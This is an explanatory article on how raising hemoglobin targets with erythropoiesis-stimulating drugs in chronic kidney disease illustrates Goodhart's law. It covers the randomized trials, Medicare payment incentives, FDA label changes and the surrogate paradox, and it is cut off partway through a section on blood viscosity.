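# Hemoglobin targets in kidney disease as an example of Goodhart's law

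## Why doctors aimed for higher hemoglobin

Chronic kidney disease is a lasting loss of kidney function. In its later stages, most patients develop anemia, a shortage of red blood cells. Doctors recognize anemia by a low level of hemoglobin, the protein in those cells that carries oxygen. Patients with low hemoglobin die sooner and have more heart disease than those with higher hemoglobin, and from the 1990s doctors used drugs to raise it toward normal. Large randomized trials later found no cardiovascular benefit from the higher targets, and in some trials patients with the higher target did worse.

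The episode is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people or systems act to raise the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known, shorter version, usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Such a measure is a proxy, a stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization breaks the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. They consider the problem fundamental to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

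Doctors treating kidney disease wanted their patients to live longer with less heart disease, and they used hemoglobin as a proxy for that goal. A routine blood test measures hemoglobin, but a difference in survival shows up only across hundreds of patients and several years.

### Anemia and erythropoietin

Healthy kidneys regulate the supply of red cells through a hormone, erythropoietin. When the body's tissues run short of oxygen, cells in the kidney make more of it, and the hormone prompts immature cells in the bone marrow to multiply and mature into red cells. The hormone's blood level can rise a thousandfold in the short term, according to *Final Decision Memorandum for CAG # 00413N* (Jacques, Syrek Jensen and colleagues, 2011), an evidence review for the US public insurer Medicare. In kidney disease, the cells that make erythropoietin can turn into scar-forming cells, as *The Role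 of Erythropoietin in Metabolic Regulation* explains, and production of the hormone falls.

Jacques and colleagues list many causes of low hemoglobin besides the missing hormone. Waste products that the kidneys no longer clear shorten the life of red cells and suppress the bone marrow. Patients bleed from the gut, lose some blood in the dialysis machine, and often eat too little iron. Inflammation and infection make the marrow resist both natural and injected erythropoietin. A low hemoglobin can therefore be a sign of several kinds of illness at once.

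Laboratories measure hemoglobin in grams per deciliter of blood (g/dL). *Use of Epoetin for Anemia in Chronic Renal Failure* (Flamm, Aronson and Bohn, 2001), an evidence review for the US government, gives averages of about 16 for healthy men and 14 for healthy women. Many of the older studies instead report hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells make up, which is roughly three times the hemoglobin figure. A hematocrit of 36 percent therefore corresponds to a hemoglobin of about 12 g/dL. The current international guideline, summarized in *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline* (Babitt, Berns and colleagues, 2026), defines anemia as hemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women and 13 in men. More than half of patients in the two most advanced stages of kidney disease have levels below these thresholds.

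Until the late 1980s, doctors treated this anemia mainly with blood transfusions and sometimes with anabolic steroids. Transfusions can cause reactions and prime a patient's immune system against a later kidney transplant. In 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved epoetin, a manufactured form of erythropoietin and the first of the erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs). A longer-acting ESA, darbepoetin, followed in 2001. Demirjian and Nurko (2008), in *Anemia of chronic kidney disease*, call the change in care revolutionary, chiefly because patients with kidney failure could avoid the transfusions that had been the norm. They found the evidence for better quality of life less compelling.

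The drug soon spread beyond the patients for whom the FDA had first approved it. *Do Safety Warnings Change Prescribing among the US Dialysis Population* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues) describes the drug's original purpose as treating dialysis patients who depended on transfusions, perhaps 10 to 30 percent of all dialysis patients in 1988. Within two decades, virtually every US dialysis patient received an ESA.

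### Evidence for a drug, target for a dose

Regulators used hemoglobin as evidence that the drugs worked. Doctors used it as a target for adjusting the dose.

When regulators approved the drugs, hemoglobin was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome that matters to patients. The outcome here was modest, a reduced need for transfusions. FDA's *Reassessment of the Risks of Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESAs)* (2007) calls hemoglobin "a form of surrogate" for it. Epoetin's manufacturer had shown that the drug raised hemoglobin enough to spare patients transfusions, and darbepoetin's studies mostly showed that it raised hemoglobin about as well as an existing drug. Inferring fewer transfusions from higher hemoglobin is fairly safe, since low hemoglobin is a large part of why doctors order transfusions.

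To set the dose, a doctor chooses a target hemoglobin, tests the patient's blood at intervals, and raises or lowers the dose according to the result. The level the patient reaches, called the achieved hemoglobin, depends on the patient's health as well as the dose. The goal of avoiding transfusions did not determine what the target should be, because FDA had no data tying any particular hemoglobin level to a reduced need for transfusions, and the approval studies had generally not compared targets. In 2010, FDA staff members still wrote in *Erythropoiesis stimulating agents* that "optimal hemoglobin targets have never been established".

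Doctors who preferred a target of 12 or 13 to one of 10 had to believe that the extra hemoglobin would do further good, above all by protecting the heart and lengthening life. Goodhart's law is relevant here because doctors were raising a measure, hemoglobin, to get these other benefits.

### The case for aiming higher

Much of the case for higher hemoglobin came from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning their treatment. In one of the most careful, *The impact of anemia on cardiomyopathy, morbidity, and mortality*, Foley, Parfrey and colleagues (1996) followed 432 Canadian patients who started dialysis between 1982 and 1991. They tracked the patients for an average of 41 months and adjusted for age, diabetes, existing heart disease, blood pressure and a blood protein that reflects nutrition and illness. Each 1 g/dL decrease in average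 hemoglobin was associated with a 14 percent higher risk of death, a 28 percent higher risk of new heart failure, and 46 percent higher odds of an enlarged left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Foley and colleagues called anemia "an easily reversible feature" of kidney failure, and treating it appealed to doctors because they could do so with an injection.

The study could not show how far doctors should correct anemia. Average hemoglobin in the group was only 8.8 g/dL, and most of the patients had enrolled before epoetin was in routine use. Fishbane, a kidney specialist who reviewed the work, thought it was the best evidence to date of a link between anemia, heart disease and death. He also warned against concluding from it that doctors should raise their targets, because so few patients had hemoglobin levels in the range under debate.

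Larger studies came closer to that range. *Hematocrit Level and Associated Mortality in Hemodialysis Patients* (Ma, Ebben and colleagues, 1999) compared the hematocrits of Medicare dialysis patients in the second half of 1993 with deaths over the following year. After adjustment for other diseases, patients below 30 percent (about 10 g/dL) had a 12 to 33 percent higher risk of death than patients between 30 and 33 percent. Patients between 33 and 36 percent had a risk only 4 percent lower than the 30 to 33 percent group, an estimate that Ma and colleagues described as sensitive to sample size. Another analysis, *Impact of hematocrit on morbidity and mortality*, put the advantage of the 33 to 36 percent range at 7 percent.

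The evidence on hematocrits above 36 percent was contradictory. Flamm and colleagues found three large database studies that compared death rates above and below that level. One reported higher mortality above it, one found no significant difference, and one, available only as a conference abstract, reported lower mortality. They doubted that such data could settle the question, because Medicare paid for treatment to hematocrits over 36 percent only in patients with an additional illness, so the patients in the high group were unusual. They concluded in 2001 that the evidence could not show whether targets above 36 percent were better than lower ones.

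Higher targets were still attractive because anemia was a plausible cause of heart damage. Anemic blood carries less oxygen, so the heart has to pump more of it. Foley and colleagues proposed that the left ventricle first stretches under this load, then thickens, and finally fails. Thickening was very common, affecting 75 percent of patients starting dialysis according to *Cardiac-Function and Hematocrit Level*. If anemia was the cause, correcting it might let the muscle return to its normal size. Small studies after epoetin's approval raised hopes that normal hemoglobin would lead to fewer cardiac events.

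A Canadian trial tested part of this story in 146 dialysis patients who had abnormal hearts but no symptoms, comparing hematocrit targets of about 40 and 30 percent. *The effects of anemia on cardiovascular status* (Foley, 2000) reports that the higher target did not reverse existing thickening or enlargement of the heart, but it did prevent new enlargement, and patients reported better quality of life. Foley took this as a reason to treat anemia before the heart was damaged, and noted that several trials then in progress would test the idea. Heart size is itself a surrogate endpoint, though, so even a clear success on that measure would have left open whether patients lived longer.

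This evidence made a reasonable case for raising hemoglobin from 8 g/dL to 10 or 11 in patients with severe anemia, but a weak one for raising it further to 13 or 14. In 1996, investigators had already cut short a large trial of dialysis patients with heart disease after more patients died in the group with a normal hematocrit target.

### Rising targets and rising doses

The official ranges moved up in small steps. According to Demirjian and Nurko, FDA first approved a target of 10 to 11 g/dL and widened it to 10 to 12 in 1994. In 1997 the National Kidney Foundation, a US charity whose guidelines many kidney specialists follow, endorsed 11 to 12. Jenkins (2007), the head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, told Congress that the agency had responded to the halted trial by changing the epoetin label in 1996 to recommend against exceeding a hematocrit of 36 percent, or 12 g/dL. In 2006 the Foundation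 suggested a higher upper limit of 13.

Treatment changed more than a shift of one or two grams per deciliter in the guidelines might suggest. Demirjian and Nurko describe a "wholehearted drive" by kidney specialists through the 1990s and early 2000s, as average hemoglobin in dialysis patients rose year after year. Among Medicare patients on epoetin, the average hematocrit rose from about 28 percent in 1990 to about 32 percent in 1997 (roughly 9.4 to 10.8 g/dL of hemoglobin). The average dose per injection doubled over the same years, from about 2,700 units to 5,400. Thamer and colleagues report a fourfold rise in the average dose between 1991 and 2005. They also cite studies in which doctors routinely aimed for the top of the FDA's range and often overshot it. In their own sample of Medicare dialysis patients from 2004 to 2009, 46 percent had hematocrits above 36 percent.

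By then many in the field no longer thought of the drugs mainly as a way to avoid transfusions. In *The FDA Black Box Warning for ESAs*, the American Association of Kidney Patients objected to a later FDA warning. It acknowledged that avoiding transfusions had been the drugs' original purpose, but it defended a hemoglobin above 11 as the standard of care because it believed that level gave patients the best health.

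### What Medicare paid for

Medicare covers most Americans on dialysis, so its payment rules shaped what dialysis centers earned from each dose. At first it paid a flat $40 per injection for doses under 10,000 units, so a center that gave less drug kept more of the money, as the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) pointed out. Doses in this period were low, at 2,400 units against a recommended 4,000, according to a summary of research on dialysis payment from Brown University (2012).

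In January 1991 Medicare switched to paying by the amount, at $11 per 1,000 units, and the incentive reversed. The average dose rose from about 2,700 units at the end of 1990 to about 3,400 a year later. Since patients had been getting less than the recommended dose, some of that increase was probably good medicine. But the payment rule gave centers no reason to stop raising doses once patients were getting the recommended amount.

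Medicare's basic payment for a dialysis session barely changed in two decades and, according to Thamer and colleagues, lost about 65 percent of its value to inflation, while ESAs came to supply around a quarter of dialysis facilities' profits. Large chains did especially well because they could buy the drugs at a discount. A later reform tied payment for ESAs to the manufacturer's average sales price plus 6 percent. *End-Stage Renal Disease* (2006), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, found that the new rules had not removed the incentive to overuse the drugs.

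Payment and medical belief both pushed doses up for most of this period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The best evidence that money mattered comes from a 2007 study reported in *Anemia treatment varies between profits, nonprofits* (Glendinning, 2007). It found that for-profit centers consistently ordered higher epoetin doses for their Medicare patients than nonprofit ones, although doctors at both had the same published research to go on. Medicare has since included the drugs in a single payment for dialysis, so extra doses bring no extra revenue. MedPAC (2025), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that use of the drugs covered by that payment, including ESAs, has fallen since 2010 with little or no measurable effect on patients' health.

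## What the trials found and how regulators responded

Observational studies could not show whether patients lived longer because their hemoglobin was higher, or had higher hemoglobin because they were healthier. A randomized trial can distinguish these explanations because it assigns patients to hemoglobin targets at random, so the groups start out about equally sick. Four large trials reported between 1998 and 2009 found different harms.

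### The Normal Hematocrit Trial

The Normal Hematocrit Trial, which ended ahead of schedule in 1996, enrolled 1,265 dialysis patients who had heart failure or ischemic heart disease (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle) and already took epoetin. Investigators kept half the patients at a hematocrit of about 30 percent and raised the target for the other half to 42 percent, or roughly 14 g/dL of hemoglobin. To reach the higher target, doctors increased the epoetin dose by half at the outset and then in further steps every two weeks. The main outcome was the time until a patient died or had a first nonfatal heart attack.

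The 1998 journal article covered 1,233 of the patients. In the normal-hematocrit group, 183 had died and 19 had survived a heart attack, against 150 and 14 in the low-hematocrit group. The article reported a risk ratio of 1.3, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.9 to 1.9. Because that range includes 1, which means no difference, readers could attribute the excess to chance. The final data, which the FDA later reported, showed 221 deaths against 185. Clots in the vascular access, the blood vessel connection used for dialysis, affected 39 percent of the normal-hematocrit group and 29 percent of the low-hematocrit group. Fewer patients in the normal-hematocrit group needed a transfusion, 30 percent against 38 percent.

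Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared the 1998 article with the trial report filed with the FDA in 1996. The article gave a confidence interval of about 99.9 percent, which is much wider than the usual 95 percent interval, without mentioning the difference. The wider interval came from a stricter standard that investigators apply when they check results repeatedly during a trial, because each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. With the full data and an ordinary 95 percent interval, the risk ratio was 1.28, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.56, which excludes 1.

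Coyne also found that the article left out the risk of death from any cause, which was 27 percent higher with the higher target (interval 4 to 54 percent). The article reported no increase in hospital admissions, although the filed report showed one. It reported better physical function in patients who achieved a higher hematocrit, but patients assigned to the higher target had no better physical function than the others.

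Coyne thinks that full disclosure would probably have raised doubts about epoetin years earlier. That is plausible, but the drug's label had included the mortality finding since 1996, and average hemoglobin in dialysis patients kept rising. Some of the missing data appeared in *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009). KDIGO (2026), the international group that writes the current guideline, still repeats the original version, giving the trial's size as 1,233 and mentioning reports of higher physical functioning in the high-target group.

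### CHOIR

The Normal Hematocrit Trial left open whether patients with less advanced kidney disease would benefit from a higher hemoglobin target. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial of 1,432 such patients at 130 US sites. None was on dialysis or had taken epoetin before, and all had hemoglobin below 11 g/dL. The investigators assigned them to a target of 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL, expecting the higher target to reduce deaths and cardiovascular complications.

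The main outcome was a composite of death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart failure, counting only the first event in each patient. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high group had an event, against 97 in the low group. The hazard ratio, the rate of events in the high group divided by the rate in the low group, was 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74). There was about one extra event for every 25 patients given the higher target.

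No single component differed significantly between the groups. *Epoetins for the management of anaemia in patients with chronic renal disease* (2007), a review by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, reports that deaths (52 against 36) and heart failure admissions (64 against 47) accounted for the excess. Each group had 12 strokes, and the numbers of heart attacks were nearly equal.

Several features of the trial weaken the evidence of harm:

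- **Early stopping.** An independent safety board recommended ending the trial in May 2005, at the second of four planned interim analyses. The results had not crossed any preset statistical limit. The board judged that the chance of ever demonstrating a benefit was below 5 percent, and it also considered side effects and quality of life. The trial therefore ended with 222 events instead of the 295 or more that the investigators had planned for, which made the estimate less precise.
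- **Withdrawals.** 549 patients (38 percent) left before the trial ended without having had an event. Of these, 242 left because they needed dialysis or a transplant, at which point the protocol ended their follow-up. Counting the start of such treatment as an event gave a similar hazard ratio, 1.28 (1.07 to 1.54). That check does not cover the other 307, although their numbers were similar in the two groups.
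- **Baseline imbalances.** More patients in the high group reported a history of high blood pressure or had already had coronary bypass surgery. Both could have raised their risk regardless of the target.
- **Lack of blinding.** Doctors and patients knew which target applied, which could have influenced decisions about heart failure admissions. The committee that classified the events did not know.

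The evidence against a benefit is much firmer. Patients in the high-target group needed nearly twice the dose, about 11,200 units a week compared with 6,300, and reached an average of only 12.6 g/dL. Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both groups. Even transfusions, which the FDA had approved the drug to reduce, were only slightly less common with the higher target (8.8 percent compared with 10.0 percent).

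### CREATE

*Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006), published in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports on a second trial, CREATE. The trial tested whether doctors should correct anemia early, before it damaged the heart. It enrolled 603 patients outside the United States with mild to moderate anemia (hemoglobin of 11 to 12.5 g/dL). One group started epoetin at once, with a target of 13 to 15 g/dL. The other group started only if their hemoglobin fell below 10.5, with a target of 10.5 to 11.5.

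Over three years, 58 patients (19 percent) in the high group and 47 (16 percent) in the low group had a cardiovascular event, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the high group had more events, the article's hazard ratio of 0.78 (0.53 to 1.14) almost certainly divides the low group's rate by the high group's. Deaths in MHRA's table follow the same pattern, with 31 in the high group, 21 in the low group and a printed ratio of 0.66. Inverted to match the other trials, the main hazard ratio is about 1.28, with an interval of roughly 0.88 to 1.89.

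That estimate is close to CHOIR's but too imprecise to confirm it. The investigators had planned for 200 events and recorded 105. When they stopped counting events at the start of dialysis, as CHOIR had done, the ratio was 1.04, which is practically no difference.

More patients in the high group needed dialysis (127 against 111, P = 0.03), although measured kidney function declined at a similar rate in both groups. High blood pressure was also more common in the high group (30 percent against 20). The mass of the left ventricle stayed stable in both groups, so early correction did not visibly protect against the thickening that had worried cardiologists and kidney specialists.

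In CREATE, patients assigned to the higher hemoglobin target scored better on six measures of quality of life in the first year, including physical function and vitality, but in the second year only general health and vitality still differed significantly. This trial was not blinded either, and patients who know they are receiving more intensive treatment may rate their health more favorably.

### TREAT

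*A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) describes the largest of the four trials and the only one that used a placebo. The trial enrolled 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anemia, none of them on dialysis. Half received darbepoetin with a hemoglobin target of about 13 g/dL. The other half received a placebo, plus darbepoetin as a rescue treatment whenever their hemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment a patient was getting.

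The groups did not differ significantly on either of the trial's two main outcomes. Death or a cardiovascular event occurred in 632 patients on darbepoetin and 602 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.17). Death or kidney failure occurred in 652 and 618, respectively (hazard ratio 1.06, interval 0.95 to 1.19). But strokes nearly doubled, from 53 on placebo to 101 on darbepoetin (hazard ratio 1.92, interval 1.38 to 2.68). Because the trial was blinded and recorded so many events, this is the clearest evidence of a specific harm in any of the four trials.

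Darbepoetin did reduce transfusions. In the darbepoetin group, 297 patients needed one, compared with 496 on placebo. For every 100 patients treated over a median of 29 months, about ten fewer needed a transfusion and two to three more had a stroke. Pfeffer and colleagues found only a modest improvement in fatigue and concluded that for many people the risk of stroke would outweigh the benefits.

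TREAT compared routine darbepoetin treatment aimed at a near-normal hemoglobin level with occasional treatment of severe anemia. It did not compare two targets in patients who all took the drug throughout. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events With Aranesp Therapy* (2009) reports that 46 percent of the placebo group received at least one rescue dose, and median hemoglobin was 12.5 g/dL on darbepoetin and 10.6 on placebo. Fewer patients in the darbepoetin group had a history of heart failure at the start, which should if anything have favored the drug.

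### How far the trials agree

CHOIR, CREATE and TREAT found different harms in the higher-target groups. CHOIR found more deaths and heart failure admissions combined, but no difference in strokes. TREAT found more strokes, but no significant difference in deaths. CREATE found no significant cardiovascular harm, but more patients needed dialysis. The table shows the share of patients with each event, listing the higher-target group first, and uses figures from the FDA, the MHRA and the American College of Cardiology.

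| Trial | Deaths | Heart attacks | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit | 35% v 29% | 3.2% v 2.5% (nonfatal) | not in main outcome |
| CHOIR | 7.3% v 5.0% | 2.5% v 2.8% | 1.7% v 1.7% |
| CREATE | 10.3% v 7.0% | 4.7% v 5.0% | 2.7% v 1.7% |
| TREAT | 20.5% v 19.5% | 6.2% v 6.4% | 5.0% v 2.6% |

Deaths were more frequent with the higher target in all four trials, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Normal Hematocrit Trial. Heart attack rates were nearly the same in both groups of every trial, although preventing heart attacks was one of the main hopes for higher hemoglobin.

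A 2007 meta-analysis by Phrommintikul and colleagues combined nine trials with 5,143 patients and found a 17 percent higher risk of death with higher hemoglobin targets (confidence interval 1 to 35 percent). The MHRA pointed out that a single trial supplied more than half the weight. Adding five trials that the main analysis had excluded lowered the estimate to 14 percent, and the confidence interval then included no effect. A 2012 meta-analysis by Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia*, pooled 24 trials with 10,361 patients and also found significantly higher mortality with higher targets.

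The evidence that higher targets increase deaths is weaker in more recent guideline reviews. The UK Renal Association's 2017 guideline cites pooled results for patients not on dialysis that show no difference in mortality but a 24 percent higher risk of cardiovascular events with higher targets (interval 2 to 51 percent). CHOIR and CREATE dominate that estimate, so it adds little independent evidence. The evidence review for KDIGO's 2026 guideline also found no difference in mortality between higher and lower targets. *Epidemiology and Risk Factors for Stroke in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that even for stroke, meta-analyses of patients not yet on dialysis have produced conflicting results.

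New trials of this size would be hard to justify, so researchers have used patient records to imitate a trial. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (2026) covers 8,628 UK dialysis patients. Over eight months, the estimated hazard ratio for death, compared with a target of 9.5 to 11.5 g/dL, was 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) for a target of 12.5 to 14.5 and 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) for a target of 10.5 to 12.5. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference in risk. Unlike the randomized trials, the analysis also depends on adjusting correctly for differences between patients.

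Together, the trials give strong evidence that near-normal hemoglobin targets do not protect the heart or lengthen life. There is good evidence that these targets increase the risk of stroke in patients like those in TREAT, and weaker evidence that they increase the risk of death.

### Changes to the drug labels

In November 2006, the month CHOIR and CREATE were published, the FDA issued a public health advisory warning of the cardiovascular risks seen in CHOIR and the Normal Hematocrit Trial. Over the next three months, the agency also learned of worrying results from several trials of conditions other than kidney disease.

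FDA's *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESAs)* describes trials in cancer and surgery patients. In a trial of 939 women with metastatic breast cancer, 8.7 percent of those on epoetin died in the first four months, compared with 3.4 percent of those on placebo. In another trial, of 989 cancer patients receiving neither chemotherapy nor radiation, 26 percent of those on darbepoetin died over 16 weeks, compared with 20 percent of those on placebo. Patients given epoetin before spinal surgery had more deep vein clots.

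In March 2007, based on the kidney, cancer and surgery trials together, FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The agency warned that ESAs increased the risk of death and serious cardiovascular events when doctors aimed for hemoglobin above 12 g/dL, and told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions. It also removed the target range from the dosing instructions and kept only the upper limit of 12, because it had no data showing that any particular level below 12 was safe.

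Before an advisory meeting that September, the manufacturers proposed restoring a target, with a range of 11 to 12 g/dL. They cited observational data in which patients with hemoglobin above 11 g/dL lived longer and felt better, the same kind of evidence that had encouraged higher targets in the 1990s. They conceded that such analyses were not definitive because of uncontrolled bias. FDA replied that no randomized trial had established a benefit from reaching any specific level.

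In November 2007 FDA nevertheless restored a range of 10 to 12 g/dL. FDA's *Information for Healthcare Professionals* (2007) describes this as part of an effort to give doctors more explicit directions. In the new label, FDA also told doctors not to keep raising the dose in patients whose hemoglobin failed to respond. It removed the quality-of-life claims for kidney patients, except those about exercise tolerance and functional ability.

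British regulators put more weight on symptoms. The advisers whose conclusions the MHRA published that month also recommended a maximum of 12 g/dL, but said doctors should adjust treatment once a patient's symptoms were under control, whatever the hemoglobin level.

After TREAT, FDA announced in June 2011 that it was again removing the "target hemoglobin range" from ESA labels (FDA, 2011). For patients not on dialysis, it advised doctors to consider starting an ESA only when hemoglobin was below 10 g/dL, and to reduce or interrupt the dose if hemoglobin rose above 10. For dialysis patients, it advised starting below 10 and cutting back as hemoglobin approached 11. FDA stressed that 10 was not a target to reach. According to BioCentury's *FDA adds more warnings to ESAs*, the agency also revised the warning to state that no trial had identified a target, dose or dosing strategy free of the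 increased risks.

The announcement listed both heart attack and stroke as risks, although heart attacks in TREAT were no more common with darbepoetin. There was still a case for lower doses, because the drug had nearly doubled the rate of stroke without improving either main outcome.

### The current ceiling

In its 2026 guideline, KDIGO recommends that doctors treating adults with ESAs aim for hemoglobin below 11.5 g/dL. It grades this as a strong recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence. KDIGO judged that most well-informed patients would rather avoid a possible stroke or other cardiovascular event than gain a small, uncertain improvement in quality of life.

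The exact ceiling of 11.5 g/dL is partly a matter of judgment. None of the four trials compared it with a slightly lower target, and it was the top of the low-target range in CREATE. Below the ceiling, KDIGO advises doctors to keep hemoglobin at the lowest level that meets the goals of treatment, such as reducing the risk of transfusion, and sets no single target for everyone.

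## Why higher hemoglobin did not bring better health

Higher hemoglobin targets brought no overall benefit, but within each trial group, patients who reached higher hemoglobin tended to do better. Peter Bárány pointed out in a 1998 commentary on the kidney-medicine website HDCN that in both groups of the Normal Hematocrit Trial, patients with the lowest hematocrits died most often. According to *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited*, no randomized trial up to 2009 had linked higher achieved hemoglobin to higher mortality within a treatment group.

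In *Stroke in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus, Chronic Kidney Disease* (2011), Skali, Parving and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted a stroke in the TREAT data. Patients' odds of a stroke were 18 percent higher for every 1 g/dL less hemoglobin they had at the start. Yet in the same model, patients assigned to darbepoetin, which raised hemoglobin, had about twice the odds of those assigned to placebo.

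These findings are compatible because investigators assigned the targets at random, whereas the hemoglobin that patients achieved depended partly on how sick they were.

### How illness affects both hemoglobin and survival

Inflammation is probably the most important link. It raises the level of hepcidin, a hormone that blocks the absorption of iron from food and traps iron inside the cells that recycle old red blood cells. The bone marrow runs short of usable iron even when the body has plenty stored, a state that Babitt and colleagues call iron-restricted erythropoiesis. An ESA can stimulate the marrow but cannot supply the missing iron, so patients with inflammation respond poorly to the drug.

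Bárány listed inflammation, malnutrition, low blood albumin (a protein whose level falls in illness) and too little dialysis as factors that weaken the response to epoetin and are associated with a higher risk of death. Such factors, called confounders, make low hemoglobin and death occur together whether or not one causes the other.

A further complication is that doctors raise the dose when hemoglobin is low. *Optimal and continuous anaemia control in a cohort of dialysis patients* reports that, in a Swiss group, patients with average hemoglobin below 11 g/dL received 255 units of epoetin per kilogram of body weight per week, while those at 11 or above received 137. Taken alone, these figures could suggest that epoetin lowers hemoglobin. This is an example of confounding by indication, in which the patient's condition determines the treatment, so the treatment appears to cause the condition.

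### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a trial of 200 patients with kidney disease, of whom half also have inflammation and half are otherwise healthy.

| Target | Patients | Hemoglobin reached | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 well | 11.5 g/dL | 5 (10%) |
| Low | 50 inflamed | 10.5 g/dL | 15 (30%) |
| High | 50 well | 13.5 g/dL | 6 (12%) |
| High | 50 inflamed | 11.5 g/dL, on far more drug | 18 (36%) |

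Twenty percent of patients die with the low target and 24 percent with the high target. Within each group, though, patients with higher hemoglobin die a third as often as those with lower hemoglobin. A researcher who pooled all 200 patients without knowing their targets would find death rates of 30 percent at 10.5 g/dL, 23 percent at 11.5 and 12 percent at 13.5. The researcher would naturally recommend aiming for 13.5, and more people would die as a result.

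Looking only at patients who reach their target does not solve the problem. If the targets here were 11.5 and 13.5, only the well patients would reach them, and the comparison would be 6 deaths against 5, a difference too small to detect. Similarly, Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, found that CHOIR patients who achieved their target had better outcomes than those who did not, and that among those who achieved it, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. This does not establish that 13.5 is safe for anyone who can reach it, because significantly more patients failed to reach the high target than the low one, and those who reached the high target were therefore probably a healthier group.

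### The surrogate paradox

A higher target can affect patients through both hemoglobin and the drug used to raise it. More red cells carry more oxygen but also thicken the blood, and an ESA might harm blood vessels or promote clotting whatever the hemoglobin level. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, improvements in a surrogate such as hemoglobin can still predict improvements in survival if the drug's toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, but toxicity that grows with the benefit can cancel it out. ESAs may be closer to the second case, because raising a given patient's hemoglobin further takes more drug.

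The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with good outcomes but worsens the outcome itself. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Let S be the surrogate and Y the outcome, with larger values better for both, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 mark treated and untreated patients.

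- Within each group, patients with a higher surrogate do at least as well as patients with a lower one. Formally, P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) does not fall as s rises, where a is 1 or 0.
- Treatment shifts the surrogate upward, or at least never downward: P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s.

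In the invented trial, the high target is the treatment, hemoglobin is the surrogate and survival is the outcome. Survival rises with hemoglobin in both groups, from 70 to 90 percent with the low target and from 64 to 88 percent with the high one. The high target also raises hemoglobin. The example breaks only the condition that patients with the same surrogate value have the same chance of survival under either treatment. At 11.5 g/dL, the only level found in both groups, 64 percent of high-target patients survive, compared with 90 percent of low-target patients.

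Most of that gap arises because the high-target patients at 11.5 are the inflamed ones, while the low-target patients at 11.5 are well. Suppose the higher target harmed nobody, so that 10 percent of well patients and 30 percent of inflamed patients died in both groups. Survival at 11.5 would still be 70 percent in the high-target group and 90 percent in the low-target group, which violates the condition, yet total deaths would be equal and there would be no paradox. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) make the general point in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation is hard to interpret.

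The high target does harm patients in the example, raising deaths from 10 to 12 percent among well patients and from 30 to 36 percent among inflamed patients. But in both groups, patients with the high target had more hemoglobin and received more of the drug than those with the low target, so we can't tell from the table whether the hemoglobin or the drug caused the extra deaths.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions about mechanisms that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients directly, rather than through the surrogate? Might confounding explain why the surrogate goes with good outcomes? And might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects outcomes? With hemoglobin, the answer to each could be yes. The third could apply because the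 drug raises hemoglobin most easily in patients who respond well to it, and they may have the least to gain.

Even proof that higher hemoglobin itself improves health would not show that a treatment that raises it does too. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that a treatment can make the outcome worse even when it raises a surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

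### Thicker blood, clots and blood pressure

The oldest explanation for the harm is that the higher hemoglobin itself caused it. Extra red cells make blood more viscous, which raises the resistance of the blood vessels and may raise blood pressure. Some researchers worried most about the early months of treatment, when hemoglobin rises fast.

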